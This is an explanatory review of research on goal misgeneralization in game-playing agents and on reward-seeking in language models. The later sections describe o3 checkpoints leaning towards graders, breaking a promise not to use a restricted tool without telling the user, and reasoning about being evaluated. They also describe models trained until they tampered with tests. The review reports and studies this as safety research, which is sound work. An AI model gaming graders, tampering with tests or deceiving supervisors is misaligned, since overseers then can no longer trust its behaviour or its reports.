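Skoutnev and colleagues say that Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, has much the same loop as Twin but works out the goal and the rules together. Zeng and colleagues report a score of 98.98% on the public games, although they could fall back on a second language model and keep the better result for each game. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) describes a Schema run on the game ar25 in which the model wrote that the goal was still unknown. It listed several possibilities, such as aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template, and used the game's feedback to identify the right one.

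An agent can also play without any goal hypothesis. Courtis and colleagues describe a graph-search program by Rudakov, Shock and Cowley that treats each screen as a point on a map and each action as a path between points. The program keeps returning to screens with untried actions and tries one.

Given enough time, such a search can reach screens deep in a game, but it wastes most of its actions. If each of the eight tiles around a key can be either of two colours, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible arrangements. A player who understands the key needs at most eight clicks, while one who doesn't may have to try most of the arrangements. Skoutnev and colleagues describe the action efficiency of this kind of search as near zero.

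### Levels won on a wrong theory

Twin has to write its beliefs as code, which the harness checks against every past move. A language model that plays directly can hold a false belief for much longer.

ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two models from the first half of 2026 that scored below 1% on the semi-private games. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in ordinary runs, so ARC Prize used a separate setup that prompted it to describe its thinking.

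The analysis doesn't give the frequency of each mistake. Newer models also score far higher, with GPT-6 Astra reaching 99.9% in September. The replays are therefore more useful as examples of how guesses go wrong than as evidence of what current models can do.

Both models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and CoinRun. In ls20, the player has to change the shape of a key until it fits a door, but GPT-5.5 mistook the game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. After such a mistake, a model pursues the familiar game's goal and wastes actions on controls and targets that don't exist.

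In other games, a model understood the controls but not the goal. In its first six steps of cd82, Opus 4.7 noticed that one action rotates a container and another pours or dips paint. It never worked out that it should combine them to copy the picture in the top-left corner, and it scored 0%.

The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. The player can switch between the characters, but Opus 4.7 believed that clicking teleported the active one. ARC Prize doesn't explain how this belief arose, but the model may have mistaken switching to a character on the other side of the screen for teleporting there.

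Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions with this theory. The human baseline is 28 actions, so the level score was (28/37)², or about 57%. The first of seven levels has little weight, so Opus scored about 2% for the game. An agent that understood the click perfectly but wasted nine moves would have received the same score.

The second level requires the player to match shapes and push objects. Opus inferred a false goal from its earlier mistake about a control, and it did not recover from this error during the run. ARC Prize summarizes the false goal as "click each target to fill it".

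ARC Prize calls the first win a coincidence, since Opus misunderstood a control but the level was forgiving enough that it won anyway. The completion signal was correct, because Opus had finished the level, but it also made Opus more confident in a theory that had nothing to do with why it won. Twin's replay check is designed to catch this kind of error. A program in which clicking teleports a character would probably have failed to reproduce the screens in the log, and the model would have had to fix it before moving on.

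Winning a level for the right reason didn't guarantee later success either. In ar25, Opus recognized by step 4 that objects move as mirror images, and it cleared the first level. In the second level, the mirror line can also move. Opus discovered this at step 227, but it had also begun to invent rules about punching holes and needing a flip, and it got no further.

GPT-5.5 tended to make the opposite mistake. It noticed the mirror effect in ar25 but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59 it correctly identified the two outlines and the second character but never committed to a plan based on them.

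### What people expect and what they correct

People also have to guess the goal of an unfamiliar game. Liu and colleagues recruited paid participants online and asked them to think aloud while they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They told participants that the goal of each game was unknown. They analysed 144 winning runs by 64 people and compared them with records from language models, including 119 winning runs by models with harnesses.

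The researchers listed the mechanisms in each game, such as what a button does or how an enemy moves, then looked for when each mechanism first took effect and when the player first understood it. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling. When the researchers checked 100 of its judgements about a player's understanding, 97 were correct.

In 1,425 cases, both the moment the player understood a mechanism and the moment they saw it happen could be identified. The player understood it before seeing it in 57 of these cases (4.0%). In tu93, for example, a participant picked out a green spot as the goal well before reaching it, and headed for it. For five setups of models with harnesses, the share was between 7.3% and 11.3%.

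The models may be better at anticipating mechanisms, but people also leave many of their expectations unspoken. Neither set of figures can be compared with Twin's 87.2%, which covers only goals.

Liu and colleagues found analogies to familiar games in 37 of the 144 human runs (26%) and 26 of the 119 model runs (22%). A participant playing bp35 thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea. One model compared lf52 to peg solitaire, and another compared ft09 to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours.

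All of these players went on to win, so analogies can't have ruined the runs that ARC Prize studied. More likely, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed because they didn't drop an analogy when the game contradicted it, or didn't replace it with anything better.

Liu and colleagues also recorded cases in which a player accepted a false belief about a mechanism, and checked whether the player later corrected it:

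| | Human runs | Model runs with harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Winning runs | 144 | 119 |
| False beliefs about mechanisms | 15 | 593 |
| Later corrected | 11 (73%) | 451 (76%) |
| Occasions when the goal was still unclear | 57 | 83 |
| Player had at least one candidate goal in mind | 36 (63%) | 79 (95%) |

The correction rates for people and models are almost the same, though the human rate is based on only 15 cases. Researchers found about one false belief for every ten human runs and five for every model run. But the models wrote their beliefs down in notes and code, where researchers could check them, while people said only some of what they were thinking, so the difference doesn't mean that people are 50 times more accurate.

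Both correction rates are probably too high as estimates for players in general, because the comparison includes only winners, and a player who never corrects a serious mistake is less likely to finish the game. Even among these winners, the researchers found no correction for about a quarter of the false beliefs. The players who held those beliefs still finished every level, so some of them may have been lucky throughout the game, as Opus was on the first level of ka59.

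When people were trying to learn something about a game, 41% of their actions explored something unfamiliar without any particular hypothesis, compared with 11% for the models. This fits the last row of the table, where the models nearly always had a candidate goal and people often had none. Such exploration uses up moves, but it may make a player less likely to get stuck on a wrong goal.

An agent's written record can understate what it understands. GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the public games with ARC Prize's Standard harness, and Liu and colleagues found signs that it had understood 78% of the mechanisms it could have encountered. With the Provider Adapter, which preserves more of the model's reasoning, it completed all 25 games, but they found such signs for only 41% of the mechanisms. The percentage was lower because the public record contained less of Astra's reasoning. Astra can hardly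 have understood the games less well when it completed all of them.

Good first guesses also depend on the game having a guessable goal. People designed the ARC-AGI-3 games for other people to solve, and a language model trained on human writing has learned many of the designers' expectations. Liu and colleagues propose new games whose rules contradict familiar expectations. In such a game, an agent that guesses early, as Twin does, could waste actions on a goal that looks natural but is wrong.

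## Training experiments in which the intended goal and a proxy come apart

Unlike Twin, a network that learns from reward leaves no written record of its guesses. To find out which goal it has learned, researchers have to put it in a situation where the intended goal and the proxy call for different actions, and watch what it does.

In most of these experiments, researchers train an agent in levels where the intended goal and a proxy require the same behaviour, then test it, without further training, in levels where the two require different behaviour. They also check that the agent still plays well, to rule out incompetence.

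Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of this kind in 2022. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels, and typically trained each agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The number of levels matters because an agent trained on only a few can memorize sequences of moves, which stop working when the level changes.

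### A coin that moves

In the CoinRun experiment, the coin was worth 10 points and was always against the wall at the right end of the level. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The theorem on average reward shows that a proxy can be good enough to persist through training when the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare, but in CoinRun such levels were evidently too common even at 2%.

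Agents that had never seen a misplaced coin missed it somewhat less often than a policy that ignored the coin would have, so they may have had a slight tendency to go for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they seem to have hit it only by accident.

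Shah and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, near the right-hand end. This small amount of variation was enough to make "run to the end" a poor strategy. The agents went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, including places where they had never seen one during training.

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses that estimate to measure whether an action turned out better than expected. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference.

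This could mean that the agent's goal was the wall at the end, so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, however, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall, so inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates would have given the wrong prediction of its behavior.

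### Corners, gems and keys

The maze experiments use a mouse that earns points for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

They also trained mice with the cheese placed anywhere within a square region in that corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions performed better in fully random mazes, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because heading for the corner had become an imperfect way to find the cheese during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in 2025 that standard training still produced goal misgeneralization in procedurally generated grid worlds.

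In a second maze experiment, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so position can't explain the result. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach it. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

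In the keys-and-chests experiment, the proxy, collecting keys, was a step towards the intended goal of opening chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training environments had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

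### Bad guides and needless questions

In the experiments above, researchers created the conflict by moving or replacing an object. Shah and colleagues showed that an agent's own success can also create this conflict. In one of their grid worlds, the agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster.

Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed every monster, after which shields were useless. They still favored shields over apples, although they did not ignore apples completely. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

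Another agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down, in a world that never reset. Trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. At first the agent was too clumsy to deplete the trees, so chopping faster always earned more points, and it learned to chop as fast as it could. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In other runs, trees could not return once they were all gone, so the agent could not undo its mistake and never recovered.

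The agent that followed an anti-expert around the coloured spheres differs from the other examples because it was built to learn from others, not to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. In training, the expert sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent also had to remember the route. But while the expert was present, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "do what the partner does" fitted the rewards equally well. Training also required the agent to predict where its partner was, which may have made it more inclined to follow the partner.

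Shah and colleagues found a similar failure without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before it answered. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But for 6 + 2, it generated a question about the value of 6 before it gave the answer.

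The written instructions told Gopher to give the value once it knew all the variables, so its question was unnecessary. Its behaviour fits the goal "ask at least one question, then answer", which matched all ten examples. Gopher is an old model, so this result is weak evidence of how often current models would make the same mistake.

Goal misgeneralization is hard to diagnose outside a controlled experiment. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues suggest that it trained mostly on innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" was always right. But OpenAI had also told raters to put helpfulness first during training. If the raters rewarded harmful answers, the feedback was wrong and this was not goal misgeneralization.

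### What the random seed changes

Langosco and colleagues reported that their agents' behaviour was consistent across several random seeds. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the preference for the yellow gem much more thoroughly by training over 1,000 agents.

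They first found a flaw in the original experiment. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line disappear completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The agent may often have gone for the gem because it couldn't see the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with lines and gems that stayed visible. It had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each in the same 1,000 levels.

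As in the original experiment, most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. All the agents had learned from the same procedure and kind of reward.

The researchers' explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. An image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

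| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | line | line |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |

A network can detect the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it relies on the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the line it trained on. If it relies on the red channel, the green line is invisible, so the agent goes to the gem. An apparent preference for shape in one agent and for colour in another may therefore come from which channel each network happened to rely on.

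To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line should also tend to prefer the yellow gem over the red line. The agents followed this pattern, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

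Color channels can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Instead they split about evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

Some agents also learned preferences that almost no others did. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who trained ten agents would have had about a 2% chance of getting one like it.

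The agents differed much less in skill than in preference. A typical trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, while an agent moving at random needed 96. A developer who tested only in levels like those used in training would have seen almost identical agents. Their differences appeared only when they had to choose between objects that each had only some of the yellow line's features.

### Traces of earlier goals

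Many systems go through several stages of training with different objectives, so it matters whether a later stage replaces the goal from an earlier one. Brown and Young investigated this with agents trained on one target or on two in sequence, for 3 million steps per stage.

They first checked whether an agent's choices were consistent enough to describe as preferences. For each agent, they scored every object using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, even though some of the test objects had colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

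Shape influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues reported. The difference may come partly from the objects' size in pixels. Each object in Brown and Young's mazes filled a cell of 16 by 16 pixels. In the largest of the original mazes, a cell was only two or three pixels across, too small to show much of a shape. The studies also used different networks and backgrounds, so this is only a plausible explanation.

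Training on a second target did not erase the first. Brown and Young found three patterns:

- Agents continued to value features of the first target even if the second target lacked them.
- A feature that both targets shared became more valuable than it would have been after the second stage alone.
- The new feature in the second target gained less value than it would have without the shared one.

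The paper explains these patterns with a small mathematical model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a target raises the values of its features until the target reaches a fixed total, then stops. Suppose that total is 4, all features start at zero and they all learn equally fast. If the agent trains on a red cross, "red" and "cross" each rise to 2. If it then trains on a black cross, the target starts at 2 because "cross" is already worth 2, so "black" and "cross" each rise by 1, to 1 and 3.

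| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In this example, the agent values its old target more than the one it trained on last. The model converts values into choice probabilities with the same kind of exponential formula used for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, so the agent in the second row would choose the red cross about 73% of the time. A developer who checked only that the agent could reach black crosses would not notice this preference.

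Brown and Young's full model also lets some features learn faster than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. They fitted its 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order probably explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

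Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, which is the study's weakness. They argue that the many similar combinations of targets make up for this. But the combinations can't show how much a particular agent would change if retrained, and the yellow-line experiments suggest that it could change a great deal.

### Why the failure rates are not estimates

Shah and colleagues deliberately designed many of their examples to fail, and they warn against using such examples to estimate how likely training is to produce the wrong goal. The 89% for the yellow gem is not an estimate of that probability either, because Langosco and colleagues also designed their mazes to produce this failure. The original Procgen maze puts the cheese in a random place, and they moved it to the corner to create a proxy.

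The choice of test matters as much as the choice of training levels. The first 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained appear to follow colour when the alternative is a red line, but appear divided when it is a green line. Neither test is correct, and a designer who wanted the agents to go to lines would measure two very different failure rates for the same agents.

Brown and Young's tests are more systematic because they cover every pair of 24 objects, but many pairs have no right answer. For example, a designer who trained an agent to reach a red cross has not said whether it should prefer a blue cross or a red ring.

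Still, the researchers did not create every coincidence between the intended goal and a proxy. In CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of the level by default, so the researchers only had to move it to expose the proxy. The sphere-visiting agent is a similar case. The problem can therefore arise without anyone planning it, though two examples are far too few to estimate how often it does.

Shah and colleagues propose a better way to estimate how often goal misgeneralization occurs. Researchers would list features that stayed fixed during training, vary each one in a test, and count how many of the changes lead to misgeneralization. The result would still depend on which features they listed, but the list would not be limited to features they expected to cause a failure.

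The experiments are much better at identifying causes. If researchers change only the share of moved coins or only the length of the training episodes, any difference in behaviour must come from that change or from chance, and repeating the training with several seeds helps rule out chance. A single clear case is also enough to refute the idea that correct feedback guarantees that an agent learns the intended goal.

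### Whether a maze-solving network has a goal

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object to the word "goal". An agent that runs right may only have a habit, and calling that habit a goal suggests plans and desires that nobody has found in the network.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of one of the mouse networks from the original experiments. This network had been trained in mazes with the cheese placed somewhere in the 5 by 5 region in the top-right corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged.

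The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so its failures alone would give the false impression that its goal was always the corner. Its choice depended on the maze. The researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese.

One of the three factors was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which improved predictions of the network's choices even after accounting for walking distance. An agent that planned the best route to the cheese would use only walking distance. The network seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks, which is more like habit than planning, although the researchers are less confident that straight-line distance caused its choices.

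They also found that 11 of the 128 channels (sets of internal signals) at one stage of the network track where the cheese is. When they replaced the signals in these channels with signals from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the signals came from a maze where the cheese was in the same place, the preferred move changed in only 11%. By raising one of the 32,768 signals at that stage, they could often make the mouse go to a place they chose, though this didn't work for every place.

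This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese and uses that information to choose its route. By contrast, the CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues studied showed signs of having no representation of the coin. Agents can therefore miss their target for quite different reasons.

But the network has no simple setting for how strongly the mouse seeks cheese. The researchers calculated how the network's signals change when cheese is present. Subtracting that change often made the mouse behave as if there were no cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse seek cheese more. Adding the corresponding change for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, while subtracting it made no difference. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. A sceptic could instead say that it has several habits, which different mazes trigger.

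Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object more generally, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is directed towards a goal, because the answer depends on how the observer defines goals and agents. If a mouse in a maze walks to a piece of cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese or an end to hunger. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so wandering at random fits the goal of getting cheese as well as any other behaviour.

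The usual reply is that a goal only has to predict behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes this approach, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, we can ask how well a system fits the description of an agent with goals, but there is no observer-independent fact about whether it is one. Shah and colleagues' definition also depends on behaviour alone.

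To predict failures, researchers seem to need only the distinctions between goals that matter where they will use the agent. "Move right" and "go to the wall" describe the CoinRun agent equally well until the wall becomes permeable, and then only "move right" predicts what happens. Choosing a description carelessly is risky, since "go to the corner" predicts the mouse network's behaviour poorly. The better prediction also came from observing behaviour, but it needed thousands of mazes and more than one goal.

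That approach is harder to apply to more complex agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that language model agents are unlikely to meet the assumptions behind results like Amin and Singh's, such as optimal behaviour and a goal that carries over perfectly to new environments.

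## Experiments on whether language models follow the grader or the developer

Researchers can test whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the corridor by moving the coin. It is harder to tell whether a language model is pursuing the intended goal or the grader's approval, because both lead to the same behaviour wherever the grader rewards what the developer intended. The most direct experiments keep the task the same and change what the model believes about the grader.

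### Why correct grading hides the difference

If the grader tests every program thoroughly, a model that tries to write working programs and one that tries to pass the grader's tests will write equally good code and get the same reward.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to make the proxy a poor strategy. Adding new training examples may not work as well for language models. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader gets full marks on any new example, so training cannot penalize it. When the grading is incorrect, the reward-seeker behaves differently from a model that follows the developer's intent, but training then favors the reward-seeker.

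A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is following the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late checkpoint from o3's training that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

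Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to tell whether it is following the grader, though. The model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, or consider so many possibilities that a reader can't tell which one determined its action. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Another language model assigned these labels, and Højmark and colleagues consider it a noisy judge.

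### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a method for checking whether a model would have acted differently if it had believed something else about its grader.

They began with choices of coding style that have no right answer. For example, a Python program can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension, and both work. The other two choices were between single and double quotation marks, and between catching errors and letting the program stop. For list comprehensions, the experiment runs like this:

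1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, set in a world where the grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions. It writes a matching set about users who prefer loops.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model under study on both sets. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, with prompts that mention neither preference.
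4. The researchers compare how often each copy uses list comprehensions.

Each set contains about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens. The documents describe only what the grader and the users want, and never an AI system acting on those wishes, because the model might then imitate that system.

| What the model follows | Copy 1: grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Copy 2: grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions |
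|---|---|---|
| The grader | More comprehensions | More loops |
| The users | More loops | More comprehensions |
| Neither | Its usual style | Its usual style |

Other versions replace the users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The researchers used the EU law as a baseline because they expected it to have little influence on a coding model.

Let *R* be the share of programs with the style in question, here list comprehensions. The measure is

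Δ = logit *R*(copy 1) − logit *R*(copy 2), where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

If copy 1 uses list comprehensions in 90% of its programs and copy 2 in 50%, then Δ = ln 9 − ln 1, or about 2.2. A positive value means the model leans towards the grader.

The simple difference, 40 percentage points, is easier to read but has a ceiling. A model that already uses comprehensions 90% of the time can't add another 40 points, however strongly the grader influences it. On the log-odds scale, going from 50% to 90% counts the same as going from 90% to 98.8%, because both multiply the odds by nine. The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every count. A model that uses comprehensions in 300 programs out of 300 is scored at 301/302.

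### Why changing one belief was not enough

In earlier trials, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about one party at a time. If a model reads that the grader rewards list comprehensions and then starts using them, it may be doing so to satisfy the grader. It may also have inferred that users like them, or the documents may have made it more likely to use them just by mentioning them.

The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an EU rule in favour of list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law and switched to list comprehensions. Models with other known targets made similar inferences. Their behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from the change whom a model was trying to please.

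Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Giving the grader and another party conflicting preferences removes the ambiguity, because a model that has read that users want loops can't be using list comprehensions for the users' sake.

### Checks on models with known targets

To check that their method did not always point to the grader, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The training tasks were unrelated to the three coding styles. When asked directly what they optimized for, the models named the right party in 99%, 82% and 94% of answers, respectively.

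On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three models. For example, when the documents gave the grader and the users opposing preferences, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 points in their use of list comprehensions.

The method did worse with the user-pleasing model on three other sets of tasks, where the average result leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had taken hold less firmly than the other two kinds. This is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users on all four sets of tasks. But anyone who looked only at the final result would have misjudged what the model was trained to do, so comparing the same model before and after training seems more trustworthy than relying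 on a single measurement.

The second check used gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research had rewarded on coding tasks until they learned to pass by tampering with the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured both models with and without this training. The figures are the gaps in favour of the grader, in percentage points, for list comprehensions on the short Python tasks, averaged over the three opposing parties.

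| Model | Original | After training that rewarded tampering |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

None of the documents mentioned tampering with tests. If the models had learned only to tamper with tests, they would have had no reason to become more responsive to a grader's preferences in coding style. It seems more likely that the training made them more inclined to follow graders in general. Redwood Research also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi, which fits the figures. However, the documents describe OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have less effect on a model from another company, such as Kimi.

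Each of these rates comes from a single training run. When the researchers repeated one run five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The five runs shared most of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

### What the o3 checkpoints did

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

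On average, the model's lean towards the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. The researchers estimated the probability of a real increase at almost exactly 1 in all three comparisons. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority.

The increase was clearest on the short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise. On tasks that combine coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader's influence had grown relative to the users' was only 17%.

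Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In their main test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use it. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The last column shows the log-odds formula applied to the two rates.

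| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise most often when it had learned that the leadership demanded honesty, which is the opposite of what a model that followed the leadership would have done.

The model had broken the promise about as often before it trained on any of the documents, so it didn't learn to break promises from the ones about a grader that rewards completion. Training on the documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped it from breaking them. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest, when its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

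The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents. The researchers suspect that both sets drew its attention to honesty. They found the same contrast between the early and late checkpoints in a second test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

One alternative explanation is that later checkpoints are just better at remembering the documents. Among the longest fifth of reasoning transcripts on ten of the task sets, the share that mentioned a preference from the documents did rise, from about 1% to 11%. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the coding-style analysis using only transcripts in which the model recalled a preference correctly and got none wrong. The lean towards the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. This is evidence against the alternative explanation,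 but the filter left very little data, keeping at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's transcripts on each of those ten task sets.

The models may not always have weighed the grader's preferences against the developer's. When they mentioned preferences in the four original sets of coding tasks, they almost always mentioned the grader's and almost never anyone else's. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks and uses them, without mentioning that the leadership wants double ones. This fits the definition of reward-seeking, because the model acts on a belief about the grader, but it doesn't show that the model considered what its developer wanted. A transcript from the promise test gives stronger evidence that the model weighed the two. In it, the model recalls that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, considers how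 the grader will score it, and then breaks its promise without telling the user.

The results also come from one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Another company's training might produce a larger increase, or none.

### Stating the preferences in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried putting the two preferences in the prompt, which takes much less work. Both o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the lean didn't consistently grow with training. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between grader and users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the later one, while the gap between grader and leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the preferences in the prompt's other instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

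The researchers think the late checkpoint was more likely to notice that the prompt looked like a test, and that its long speculation about the test made the result harder to interpret. The checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink the gaps.

The results with prompts could also be accurate, which would mean that reward-seeking never increased. The researchers consider this less likely, partly because pleasing the grader earns reward in nearly every task, so more training should favour it. They concede that the results with prompts fit either explanation, so the case for an increase depends on the experiments with documents.

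### Reasoning about the test itself

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this kind of speculation directly in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the prompt describes. For example, a model that has to fix a bug may reason about whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut, even though nobody has mentioned such tests.

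A model can metagame without seeking reward, since it might work out what the grader rewards and then do something else. It can also misjudge what the grader rewards. For example, a model being tested on whether it will refuse a dangerous instruction may recognize the test but conclude that the testers want obedience.

On alignment evaluations, which o3 had not trained on, the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it was in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% over the same part of training. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both.

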